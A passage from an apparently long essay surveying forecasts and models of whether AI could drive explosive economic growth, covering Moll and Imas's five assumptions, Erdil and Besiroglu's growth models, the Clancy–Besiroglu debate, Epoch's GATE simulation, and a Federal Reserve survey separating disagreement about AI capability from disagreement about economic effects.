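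Dourado was sure that AI would disrupt one industry, media, where nobody needs a permit, but media makes up perhaps 2 percent of world GDP. As a child in Portugal he had two television channels, and he guesses that he now has a million times as much to watch and read. He doubts that another millionfold increase would change his life at all.

His argument depends on politics, not on his remarks about what language models can't do, some of which now look wrong. But the political argument has a gap, because a legislature can repeal a rule in one vote, whereas no vote could have rebuilt thousands of factories around electric motors. The more AI could achieve without a rule, the more money is lost by keeping it, and the more money backs the campaign to repeal it.

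Data centres don't fit his argument well. They need land, construction and a lot of electricity, yet *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), documents a sharp rise in investment in them. Companies can evidently build fast when they expect a large enough reward. The boom has also pushed up the prices of direct inputs such as memory chips, as one would expect where physical supplies are scarce.

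### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Ben Moll is a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas is an economist at Google DeepMind. Their September 2026 essay combines most of these objections into one argument against double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years. They say the uncertainty is enormous and that their baseline of 4 to 5 percent isn't a forecast.

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into a growth rate. Doubling, which sounds like a lot, takes only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth also takes time to pick up. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 would require 6.1 percent a year for the other ten. The exercise keeps people from forgetting about compounding,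 but they still have to guess how rich a country could be in 2041. Most people's sense of that comes from a lifetime of growth at around 2 percent, a pattern that AI might break.

They concede that standard growth theory doesn't rule out explosive growth. In a textbook economy where capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 32 percent, because the same number of workers has to run them all. Each new machine adds less than the last, so investment alone can't sustain growth. If machines do all the work, doubling them doubles output. Growth then equals the share of output invested, divided by the ratio of capital to yearly output, minus the depreciation rate.

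Even then, explosive growth isn't automatic, because growth depends heavily on how much people invest and how much output they get for it. If people invest a quarter of output, capital is worth three years of output and depreciation is 5 percent, the fully automated economy grows by about 3 percent a year. If they invest half of output and machines become productive enough that capital is worth only two years of output, it grows by 20 percent.

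Moll and Imas think forecasts of double-digit growth depend on five assumptions all holding. One is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy, which Cowen and Dourado give reasons to doubt.

Another is that people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. They might instead spend more on things that still need human labour or a scarce physical input. In a separate essay, *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts a growing "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because of the human who provides them. He compares this to the shift that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms. Moll and Imas also mention "messy jobs", the title of a forthcoming book. *The task is not the job*, by one of the book's authors, argues that AI could automate most of a junior analyst's or programmer's tasks within 12 to 18 months without eliminating the job.

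Someone also has to buy the output. Imas illustrates the problem in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an economy of fish and coconuts. At first, machines catch the fish, and workers pick coconuts and spend their wages on both. Then someone invents a coconut harvester, and the workers have no wages left to spend. The machines' owners want only 200 fish and coconuts in total, so machines that could produce 10,000 mostly stand idle, and nobody has a reason to build more.

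This result depends on owners wanting nothing beyond their fish and coconuts. Real owners might want rockets or longer lives, and a government could tax them and give the money to everyone else. Owners could also keep buying machines to make more machines. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, that this creates a different danger, because as investment takes up more of output, the consumer market shrinks, and so do the returns that reward AI innovation. This objection is harder to dismiss than the one about satisfied owners, because high investment produced the explosive growth in the textbook arithmetic.

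The fourth assumption is that AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value. Moll and Imas count the harm AI might do among their reasons for expecting slow growth. The same potential harm could lead someone both to be alarmed about AI and to forecast 4 percent growth, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people who expect slow growth think AI is safe.

The fifth is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. Aghion and his co-authors questioned this in 2017, writing that AI may improve the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. If few discoveries remain, or if they depend on slow experiments, more intelligence won't speed them up much.

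Double-digit growth probably does not need all five assumptions. Moll and Imas cite the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues as support, because growth stays in single digits in the two milder ones. But in the extreme scenario it reaches 15 percent with almost no help from faster research, so a burst of very fast growth does not require the fifth assumption. The other four also tend to be true or false together. If AI can do nearly every job in the economy, few goods will still need human labour, so all the assumptions are more likely to hold than multiplying five separate probabilities would suggest.

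Moll has bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from three others, including William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15 percent in any one year by the end of 2033. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. Both sides break even on average if MacAskill's side has a one in five chance of winning. The threshold is well above the one in the essay, so a year of 12 percent growth would prove Moll and Imas wrong without losing Moll the bet.

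Imas later joined Moll's side, and the pot grew to $425,000. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, noticed that those betting on fast growth were mostly AI researchers and those betting against it mostly economists. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy, and also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. Economists may also extrapolate from their own surroundings, such as Cowen's Faculty Senate. People at the same company disagree too. Imas and Samuel Albanie both work at Google DeepMind, but Albanie raised his stake on fast growth when Imas bet against it.

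### Many users, shallow use

If Cowen is right, the number of people using AI could rise quickly while organisations are slow to change how they work. That is roughly what had happened by mid-2026. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, found adoption growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Effects on productivity and jobs still looked small, and they attribute the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

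The savings from AI depend on the share of firms that use it multiplied by the share of their work they use it for. Suppose 40 percent of firms use AI for 5 percent of their work and cut the cost of that work by a quarter. The economy saves 0.5 percent. If every firm used AI for 5 percent of its work, the saving would rise to 1.25 percent. If only the original 40 percent used it, but for half their work, the saving would reach 5 percent. Adoption figures that count a firm as a user after a single use are therefore a poor guide to growth.

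Revenue is a better measure of depth, because heavy users pay more than occasional ones, and by that measure AI is spreading unusually fast. In *Full Transcript* (2026), an interview for an investment podcast, Azeem Azhar put AI revenue in June 2026 at an annual rate of $175 billion, growing about three times as fast as in earlier waves such as mobile and cloud computing. That supports Cowen's guess that AI will spread faster than electricity did. But this revenue is less than 0.2 percent of world output, so it could keep growing at this pace for some time before it showed up clearly in national accounts.

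Averages across all firms can't directly test what Cowen says about hospitals, universities and ministries. Counting users there could be especially misleading. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion every day counts as a frequent user, but the hospital may still admit and bill patients as before. Every clerk in a planning office could draft letters with AI, and a permit might still take two years if the law requires a hearing and allows appeals.

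Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, is as pessimistic about growth as Cowen and, like him, doesn't blame weak technology. He thinks the United States would be lucky if AI matched the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when output per hour rose by about 3 percent a year before growth slowed. The shallow use of AI up to mid-2026 is consistent with his forecast, but also with a forecast of fast growth, because most firms have yet to change much in the early years of any technology's spread.

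### Whether AI could do the adopting

Factory owners had to work out a new layout to suit electric power, and managers and engineers had to learn it from one another. An AI that can do the work of a consultant, an engineer and a manager might redesign a firm around its own abilities. If so, the forty years that electricity took would be a poor guide to the pace of AI adoption.

The discussion at *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, includes a cautious version of this idea. America built most of its interstate highways in the 1950s and 1960s, but they had their full effect on logistics only in the 1980s and 1990s, after companies had reorganised around them. According to this argument, AI might one day do some of that reorganising, but that is "a long way off".

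Imas has since made the timing depend on something similar. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes work from November 2026 in which he and his co-authors distinguish AI that is competent at individual tasks from AI that can also handle coordination within firms. Their scenarios for research range from a doubling of output in some fields to a fifteenfold gain in computer science and statistics if AI does all the nonphysical work. If AI can soon handle coordination too, the case against fast, economy-wide automation becomes much weaker.

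AI could remove some obstacles to adoption by supplying know-how, but many have little to do with know-how. It can show a hospital how to reorganise its wards, but it can't grant a medical licence or overrule a faculty senate. In nearly all of Cowen's and Dourado's best examples, somebody has the legal power to refuse the change.

Competition has the same limit. A law firm that ignores AI will lose clients to one that doesn't, and a new company can build itself around AI from the start, without replacing an old layout. In Dourado's media industry this could happen within a few years. But a planning office has no competitors and a hospital often has few, so they don't lose customers to rivals if they stay as they are. Countries do compete, and a government that saw a rival's economy grow at 10 percent might repeal within a year rules it had defended for decades. How soon that pressure builds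 depends on when some country goes first.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that the arguments don't decisively rule it out if AI can broadly replace human labour. Moll and Imas could accept that conclusion, since they deny only that explosive growth will happen in the next 10 to 15 years.

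## The case for explosive growth and the replies to it

A company can buy more machines, and the new machines help pay for the next ones. It can also hire workers from its rivals, but that doesn't give the country more workers, and in rich countries families don't have more children when output rises. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI could remove this difference between labour and machines. If a chip running the right software can do a person's job, investors can add labour by buying chips. The extra output then helps pay for more chips, which raise output further.

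### Workers that pay for more workers

Besiroglu gives the example of a processor that costs about $50,000 and earns as much in a year as a human worker produces. If a worker also produces about $50,000 a year, the processor pays for itself in a year. An owner who spent all the earnings on more processors would have two after one year, four after two, and about a thousand after ten. National output would hardly change at first, because the United States has about 165 million workers. A million AI workers, doubling every year, would take more than seven years to match them.

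The yearly doubling depends on generous assumptions. AI has to do the whole job, including any physical parts. Each processor has to keep earning $50,000 when millions of others offer the same work, which requires more offices, vehicles and tools as well. If labour earns 70 percent of income, doubling the number of workers alone raises output by only 62 percent. Chips and electricity have to stay cheap as demand for them rises, and the owners have to reinvest every dollar.

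Reinvestment makes a huge difference. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy without technical progress, in which people invest a share *s* of output in AI workers and ordinary capital. It grows by 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs $150,000 × *s*^(10/7). The same equations give growth rates for other prices and investment shares:

| Cost of one AI worker | 20% of output invested | 40% invested | All of it invested |
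|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% | 150% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 26% | 65% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% | 30% |

These rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at 65 percent doubles in about 13 months, close to Besiroglu's example. But that rate assumes people invest all output and consume nothing. If they invest a fifth of output, which is more typical of Western countries, the same $50,000 processor gives growth of 13 percent.

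The table also leaves out depreciation. If AI workers and other capital lose 30 percent of their value each year, every figure falls by 30 percentage points, and an economy that invests a fifth of its output doesn't grow at any of the prices in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that if an AI worker costs $15,000, investing 40 percent of output would still give 30 percent growth, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

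The $15,000 is their estimate, based on chip prices at the time and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. They concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices if the brain performs ten times as many. But they expect computing prices to halve every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold difference in about eight years. The estimate doesn't include the cost of a robot body. A spot-welding robot costs around $100,000, so manual workers would belong nearer the bottom of the table.

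### AI researchers

So far, extra workers only make more of the same things. AI workers could also do research, and any number of people can use an idea at once. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with two equations:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A = c × I^λ / A^φ

Y is output, and A is total factor productivity, which stands for the stock of ideas. K is everything that investment can buy, including AI workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 percent. I is investment in research, and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress; it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the stock grows. Growth keeps accelerating if

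λ/φ + β > 1

The ratio λ/φ measures how much research effort raises productivity in the long run. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, an estimate for the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25 percent. If AI does all the work, β is about one, because duplicating every factory and its AI staff doubles output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes such machines as able to self-replicate. Doubling K and research effort would then double output and, in time, raise it another 25 percent through better ideas, making it 2.5 times as large. That is enough output to more than double K and research effort again, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

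Today K consists of machines and buildings. They earn 30 to 40 percent of income, so β is between 0.3 and 0.4 and the sum is at most 0.72. With AI workers, growth would accelerate as long as β exceeded 0.68, so scarce land or energy could weaken the feedback a good deal without stopping the acceleration.

The equation also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this. Extra researchers help only if they can split a problem into parts, work on them at the same time and put the results together. Automation could increase the number of researchers far beyond anything in the historical data, and λ might be much lower at that scale. The essay still calls a technological explosion probable.

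### Growth before 1880

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) made an earlier, historical case for the same mechanism. For most of history, better ideas produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they got richer, and growth stopped accelerating. In this argument, AI would restore the feedback loop because more output would again support more workers, who would produce more ideas.

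Some of the evidence comes from Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC, from Eurasia to tiny Flinders Island. Their ranking by population at the start exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. The odds of a perfect match by chance are 1 in 120, but the more populous regions also had more land and more species to domesticate, which could help explain their technological lead.

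Extrapolating the long-run curve gives poor forecasts. Models that fit it typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7 percent a year. One of them, by David Roodman, gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth. When Davidson adjusted this kind of model to match recent growth, explosive growth came about 40 years later.

Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at over 30 percent, and the chance of explosive growth given such AI at over a third. Together these imply a chance of explosive growth of a little over 10 percent, though his outline of the appendices gives about 30 percent. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow because population growth is slowing and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too.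 The same theory therefore supports both Crawford's fear of stagnation and the effective altruists' expectation of a take-off, depending on whether AI can do research.

### A temporary explosion

Growth could also be explosive for a decade or two without any feedback. In the weak-link calculation, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output a hundredfold, provided workers move to the remaining 10 percent. If the elasticity is one third and people still do 25 percent of tasks, output rises eightfold. The annual growth rate depends on how long the automation takes.

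| Length of the transition | Eightfold rise | Hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23% | 58% |
| 20 years | 11% | 26% |
| 40 years | 5% | 12% |
| 80 years | 3% | 6% |

Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition could last at most 30 to 40 years. Even a hundredfold rise in output would fall short of explosive growth if it were spread evenly over 40 years. But they argue that most of the rise would come near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last weak links and so raises output most.

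They consider this argument weaker than the other two, partly because it treats AI labour as unlimited. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can do most or all human work.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
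|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The gains are enormous, and cheaper training makes bans harder to enforce | Unlikely |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Land and energy leave room for roughly a hundredfold rise in output | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Computing power and software improve too fast for an 80-year delay | Unlikely |
| AI that people can't trust to do what they want | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
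| Statistics that miss the growth | Official GDP figures have shown little systematic bias | Unlikely |
| Research that is harder than expected | A growing AI workforce could be enough | Very unlikely |
| A preference for human-made goods | Output could still rise at least eightfold | Very unlikely |
| No acceleration from past technologies | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
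| Physical limits | They are too far away to bind this century | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly everything, and they call odds below 20 percent unreasonably low. Even odds are consistent with a column of "unlikely" ratings for the objections, because small chances add up. If "unlikely" meant 10 percent, "very unlikely" meant 3 percent and the objections were independent, there would be a 48 percent chance that at least one held. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections aren't independent. For example, if intelligence turns out to be less useful than they expect, AI will be worse at getting around every bottleneck, and governments will also give up less by restricting it.

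Their reply on regulation cites Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Smugglers defeated the bans. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but it is less relevant to Cowen's and Dourado's examples, where a government restricts what its own hospitals and builders may do.

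Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate roughly how likely scarce resources are to hold back growth. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and met one new bottleneck, slow population growth. From this they get a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower that estimate because people use only a small fraction of the available sunlight and habitable land. But unused land and sunlight don't guarantee fast growth, since someone still has to build the power stations and the grid.

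They also draw different conclusions from the same numbers. With a quarter of tasks left to people and an elasticity of one third, they think unreliable AI could plausibly prevent explosive growth, but a preference for human-made goods wouldn't. Growth could be explosive or not in either case, because the eightfold rise could take 10 years or 40.

### Clancy against Besiroglu

Clancy and Besiroglu debated the same question in *The Great Inflection?* in the spring of 2023. They assumed AI that can do most or all human tasks, including running companies and designing experiments. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

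Clancy doubted that growth models could be trusted so far outside experience. Growth of 20 percent a year would compress some 90 years of progress into ten, and 90 years had been enough to get from covered wagons to rockets. Besiroglu answered that growth had accelerated on this scale before, and that several East Asian economies had reached double-digit growth while catching up. Clancy accepted this as a reason not to rule out explosive growth, but pointed out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers had all transformed daily life without visibly changing the American growth rate. Besiroglu argued that this was because none of them could replace workers in general.

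Clancy then applied Aghion and colleagues' account of steady automation to invention. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks in inventing each year, people can spend more time on the rest. But if each remaining task also needs 1 percent more work, the two effects cancel out and the economy keeps growing at 2 percent. Only much faster automation, or complete automation, would change the growth rate.

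Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks would have to be very large to prevent an explosion, covering perhaps a quarter of all tasks. If machines could do the other three quarters, a tenfold increase in digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and he expected at least that much. He added that investors would focus on whatever was still scarce. Clancy objected that investors had always done this. Wages and research budgets had risen for a century, giving firms more reason and means to automate, yet the growth rate had not changed.

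Besiroglu answered what was probably Clancy's best point by arguing that past automation came in small pieces, each requiring engineers to design a machine and firms to reorganise around it. With AI, more computing power could do some of the engineers' work and make a model better at many tasks at once. He said the computing power used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold in a decade, doubling every six months, though doubling at that rate would produce only about a millionfold increase. Clancy noted that none of this had yet accelerated economic growth.

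Clancy based his own forecast on "a billion little bottlenecks". Some jobs leave no written record, so an AI might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow, and people have limited time to watch films. Much intelligence goes into contests that leave society no richer, such as advertising wars between rival products, and AI could make both sides fight harder. Besiroglu thought people could get around many delays. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of waiting for each one to fail before building the next. Clancy found such replies speculative. He didn't think any single bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but he expected bottlenecks to accumulate. Industries without them would produce more cheaply and shrink as a share of GDP.

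By the end, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth, given such AI, between 25 and 75 percent. Clancy still expected AI to raise growth but not to make it explosive, and gave no new number. He proposed meeting again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take six years at 20 percent growth and 55 at 2 percent.

Their views were closer than their odds suggest. In Clancy's example, inventing gets 1 percent harder for every 2 percent of growth. If difficulty depends on how much people have already invented, rather than on how much time has passed, automating 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year would support 20 percent growth. Much of their dispute is therefore about the yearly rate of automation.

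### GATE and a network of research

Epoch AI has since built a simulation called GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that weak links held growth back less than they expected. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then tried to slow growth by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

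Some of GATE's results are hard to believe. The default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 50 times the commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain this gap, which is a serious weakness because huge investment is one reason growth in the model is so fast. GATE also leaves out the slow diffusion that Cowen emphasises, though it omits gains in total factor productivity and rapid self-improvement by AI too, which would speed growth up. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither sceptics nor believers in an explosion have good grounds for certainty.

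*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. This makes partial automation of the wider economy look much more powerful than it does in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. But the simulation assumes fully automated software research, which no company has achieved.

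### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anton Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the Anthropic scenarios, in which faster research plays almost no role. In the three scenarios, the American economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent in 2030. Even in the fastest, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent, because physical tasks hold research back, new ideas take time to accumulate, and the model stops after four years. The model also omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it couldn't produce explosive growth whatever the inputs. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

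In the fastest scenario, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), AI outperforms people at nearly every kind of knowledge work, but adoption is incomplete and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid progress in robotics. The American public expects faster growth than Cowen does. The median answers of 10,980 American adults, run through the model, give a result close to the middle scenario.

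### What AI now does in research

AI companies have begun to report how much AI speeds up their own research, but each publishes different statistics. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers it unclear whether these statistics are the most important ones for forecasting. Favaro and Wright, whose work he cites, sorted Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI has automated it. They published only overall shares, which can hide bottlenecks. If AI could monitor a training run without help but often failed at writing the code that serves a model to users, a project that needed both would still have to wait for an engineer.

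METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 6.4 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 4.3 months from 2023 on. METR also reports that the abilities AI needs for research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

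Tadepalli used the faster of these rates to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, AI has to become able to do more research tasks, and it has to do each task with less computing power. If only efficiency improves, people hold up progress on the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has to more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles:

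efficiency: g_ν / g_R > 1

capability: g_α / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1

Here g_R is the growth of research input, and g_ν is the growth of output per unit of computing power. g_α is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

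A faster rise in time horizons would change little, because it affects capability, where his estimate already clears the required level comfortably. Efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. It accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in his result, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new models, so a chip shortage could stop an explosion even if his conditions are met.

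An explosion of this kind would accelerate AI progress, but national output might not accelerate with it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that the technology will keep improving very fast but will spread through the economy more slowly (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026).

Even if AI sped up research in every field, the effect on growth could be temporary. Under Bloom's estimate, ten times as much research effort eventually doubles productivity, a gain equal to about 35 years of growth at 2 percent. After that, growth falls back unless the richer economy funds another large increase in research. AI that does only the thinking may not increase research effort tenfold, because people still have to run the trials and build the prototypes.

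Erdil and Besiroglu point out that official growth figures could also stay low while chip production, energy use and military strength increase very fast. This could happen if people insist on human teachers and carers, and those services hold down measured output.

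## Whether growth forecasts differ over AI itself or over the economy

Two people can both forecast that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, but for different reasons. One may think AI will never do very much. The other may think it will outperform people at most work while hospitals and planning offices carry on as before. Published forecasts usually contain only the final number, so it is hard to tell whether economists and AI researchers disagree about AI or about the economy.

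### Cunningham's collection

In the estimates that the economist Tom Cunningham collected for *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), most economists expected AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and most AI insiders expected 3 to 30. Added to 2 percent growth, the lowest figure would double the economy in 33 years and the highest in two and a half. A few forecasts fall in between, such as the 2.8 points that the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek gave in 2023.

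Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He considered three economic explanations for the gap between growth forecasts: how much AI has already added to output, how fast it will spread, and how easily its services can replace human ones. He thought none of these was the main reason, and that people disagreed about how capable AI would become.

Daron Acemoglu's low forecast suggests that the disagreement is about AI itself, since he expects AI to affect few tasks, whereas models of explosive growth assume machines that can do nearly everything. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly says that low estimates are based only on what recent models can do, while high ones assume AI that can improve itself. But it also attributes the low estimates to expectations of slow adoption and limited demand, which are beliefs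 about the economy.

Published forecasts alone can't show whether forecasters disagree about AI itself or about how the economy would respond to it, because each forecaster made assumptions about both. None of them had to forecast growth under the other side's assumptions about AI. Tyler Cowen's forecast of half a percentage point is well within the economists' range, although he is optimistic about the technology.

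### Asking about AI and growth separately

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put that missing question to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy) and 401 members of the American public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could match a human professional on cost and reliability, but it did not have to be in use.

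| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do half of those that take a person a day | AI can do nearly all that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Automated labs quickly improve existing technology | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

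The average economist gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Respondents then gave an overall forecast of growth and a separate one for each scenario. These are the median forecasts of annual growth, overall and if progress is rapid:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
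| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 3.5 percent is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's conclusion. They were imagining an economy about 15 years after AI had surpassed the best human minds, and they expected it to grow a little more slowly than the American economy did in the 1950s and 1960s. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, gives their 80 percent range as 1 to 7 percent, and even 7 percent is far below explosive growth.

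The AI experts were more optimistic about growth than the economists, mainly because they expected higher growth at any given pace of AI progress. The two groups had similar expectations for AI itself. The AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 62 percent, and the economists gave it 61 percent. For the late 2040s, the AI experts' median growth forecasts were 2.6 percent after slow progress, 4.0 percent after moderate progress and 5.3 percent after rapid progress, compared with the economists' 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 percent. Weighting both sets of forecasts by the economists' odds gives averages of 3.6 percent for the AI experts and 2.6 percent for the economists, a gap of one percentage point.

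Economists most often gave slow diffusion as their reason for expecting so little growth. Some also mentioned that existential risk could lower GDP if progress was rapid, and anyone who expected economic activity to cease was instructed to enter minus 100 percent. A low growth forecast can therefore partly reflect fear of catastrophe.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the spread in forecasts comes from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about its effects. They explain the method with two hypothetical forecasters and combine slow and moderate progress into one alternative to rapid progress.

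| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Growth overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A's and B's overall forecasts are 1.6 percentage points apart. If B adopted only A's odds of rapid progress, B's forecast would rise to 3.8 percent, closing most of the gap. If B instead adopted A's growth figures but kept the original odds, the forecast would fall slightly, to 2.6 percent. A and B therefore disagree mainly about AI, and Cunningham thought the same was true of economists and insiders.

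Each forecaster is also unsure which scenario will happen and allows for a typical error of 0.6 to 0.9 points within each one. The method pools all of this and divides the total variance, a measure of how widely possible growth rates spread around their average, into four parts.

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
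| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which level AI will reach | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the real economists' growth forecasts comes from uncertainty that each of them acknowledges. The rest is disagreement, nearly all of it about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong to attribute the disagreement to views about AI itself rather than the economy.

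The 0.3 percent looks like near-agreement about AI, but the economists didn't agree. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. The figure is tiny because of how the method computes it:

disagreement about AI = variance of the odds × (difference in growth between the scenarios)²

For A and B, rapid progress changes growth by 5.4 points. For the economists, the published figures imply a difference of only about one point, so disagreement about the odds of rapid progress can't move their forecasts much. If they thought rapid progress would add seven points, all else equal, their disagreement about its odds would produce as much variance in the forecasts as their disagreement about its effects. At ten points, it would produce about twice as much. The decomposition is accurate for people who already believe that very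 capable AI changes growth only slightly, but it can't be used to identify what divides them from people who expect a large effect.

Merging slow and moderate progress hides some disagreement about AI too, since the economists' odds of slow progress varied far more than their odds of rapid progress. This probably matters little, because their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 percentage points in the 2020s. A rough calculation from the published quartiles puts this hidden disagreement below 2 percent of the variance.

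### How far the survey can settle it

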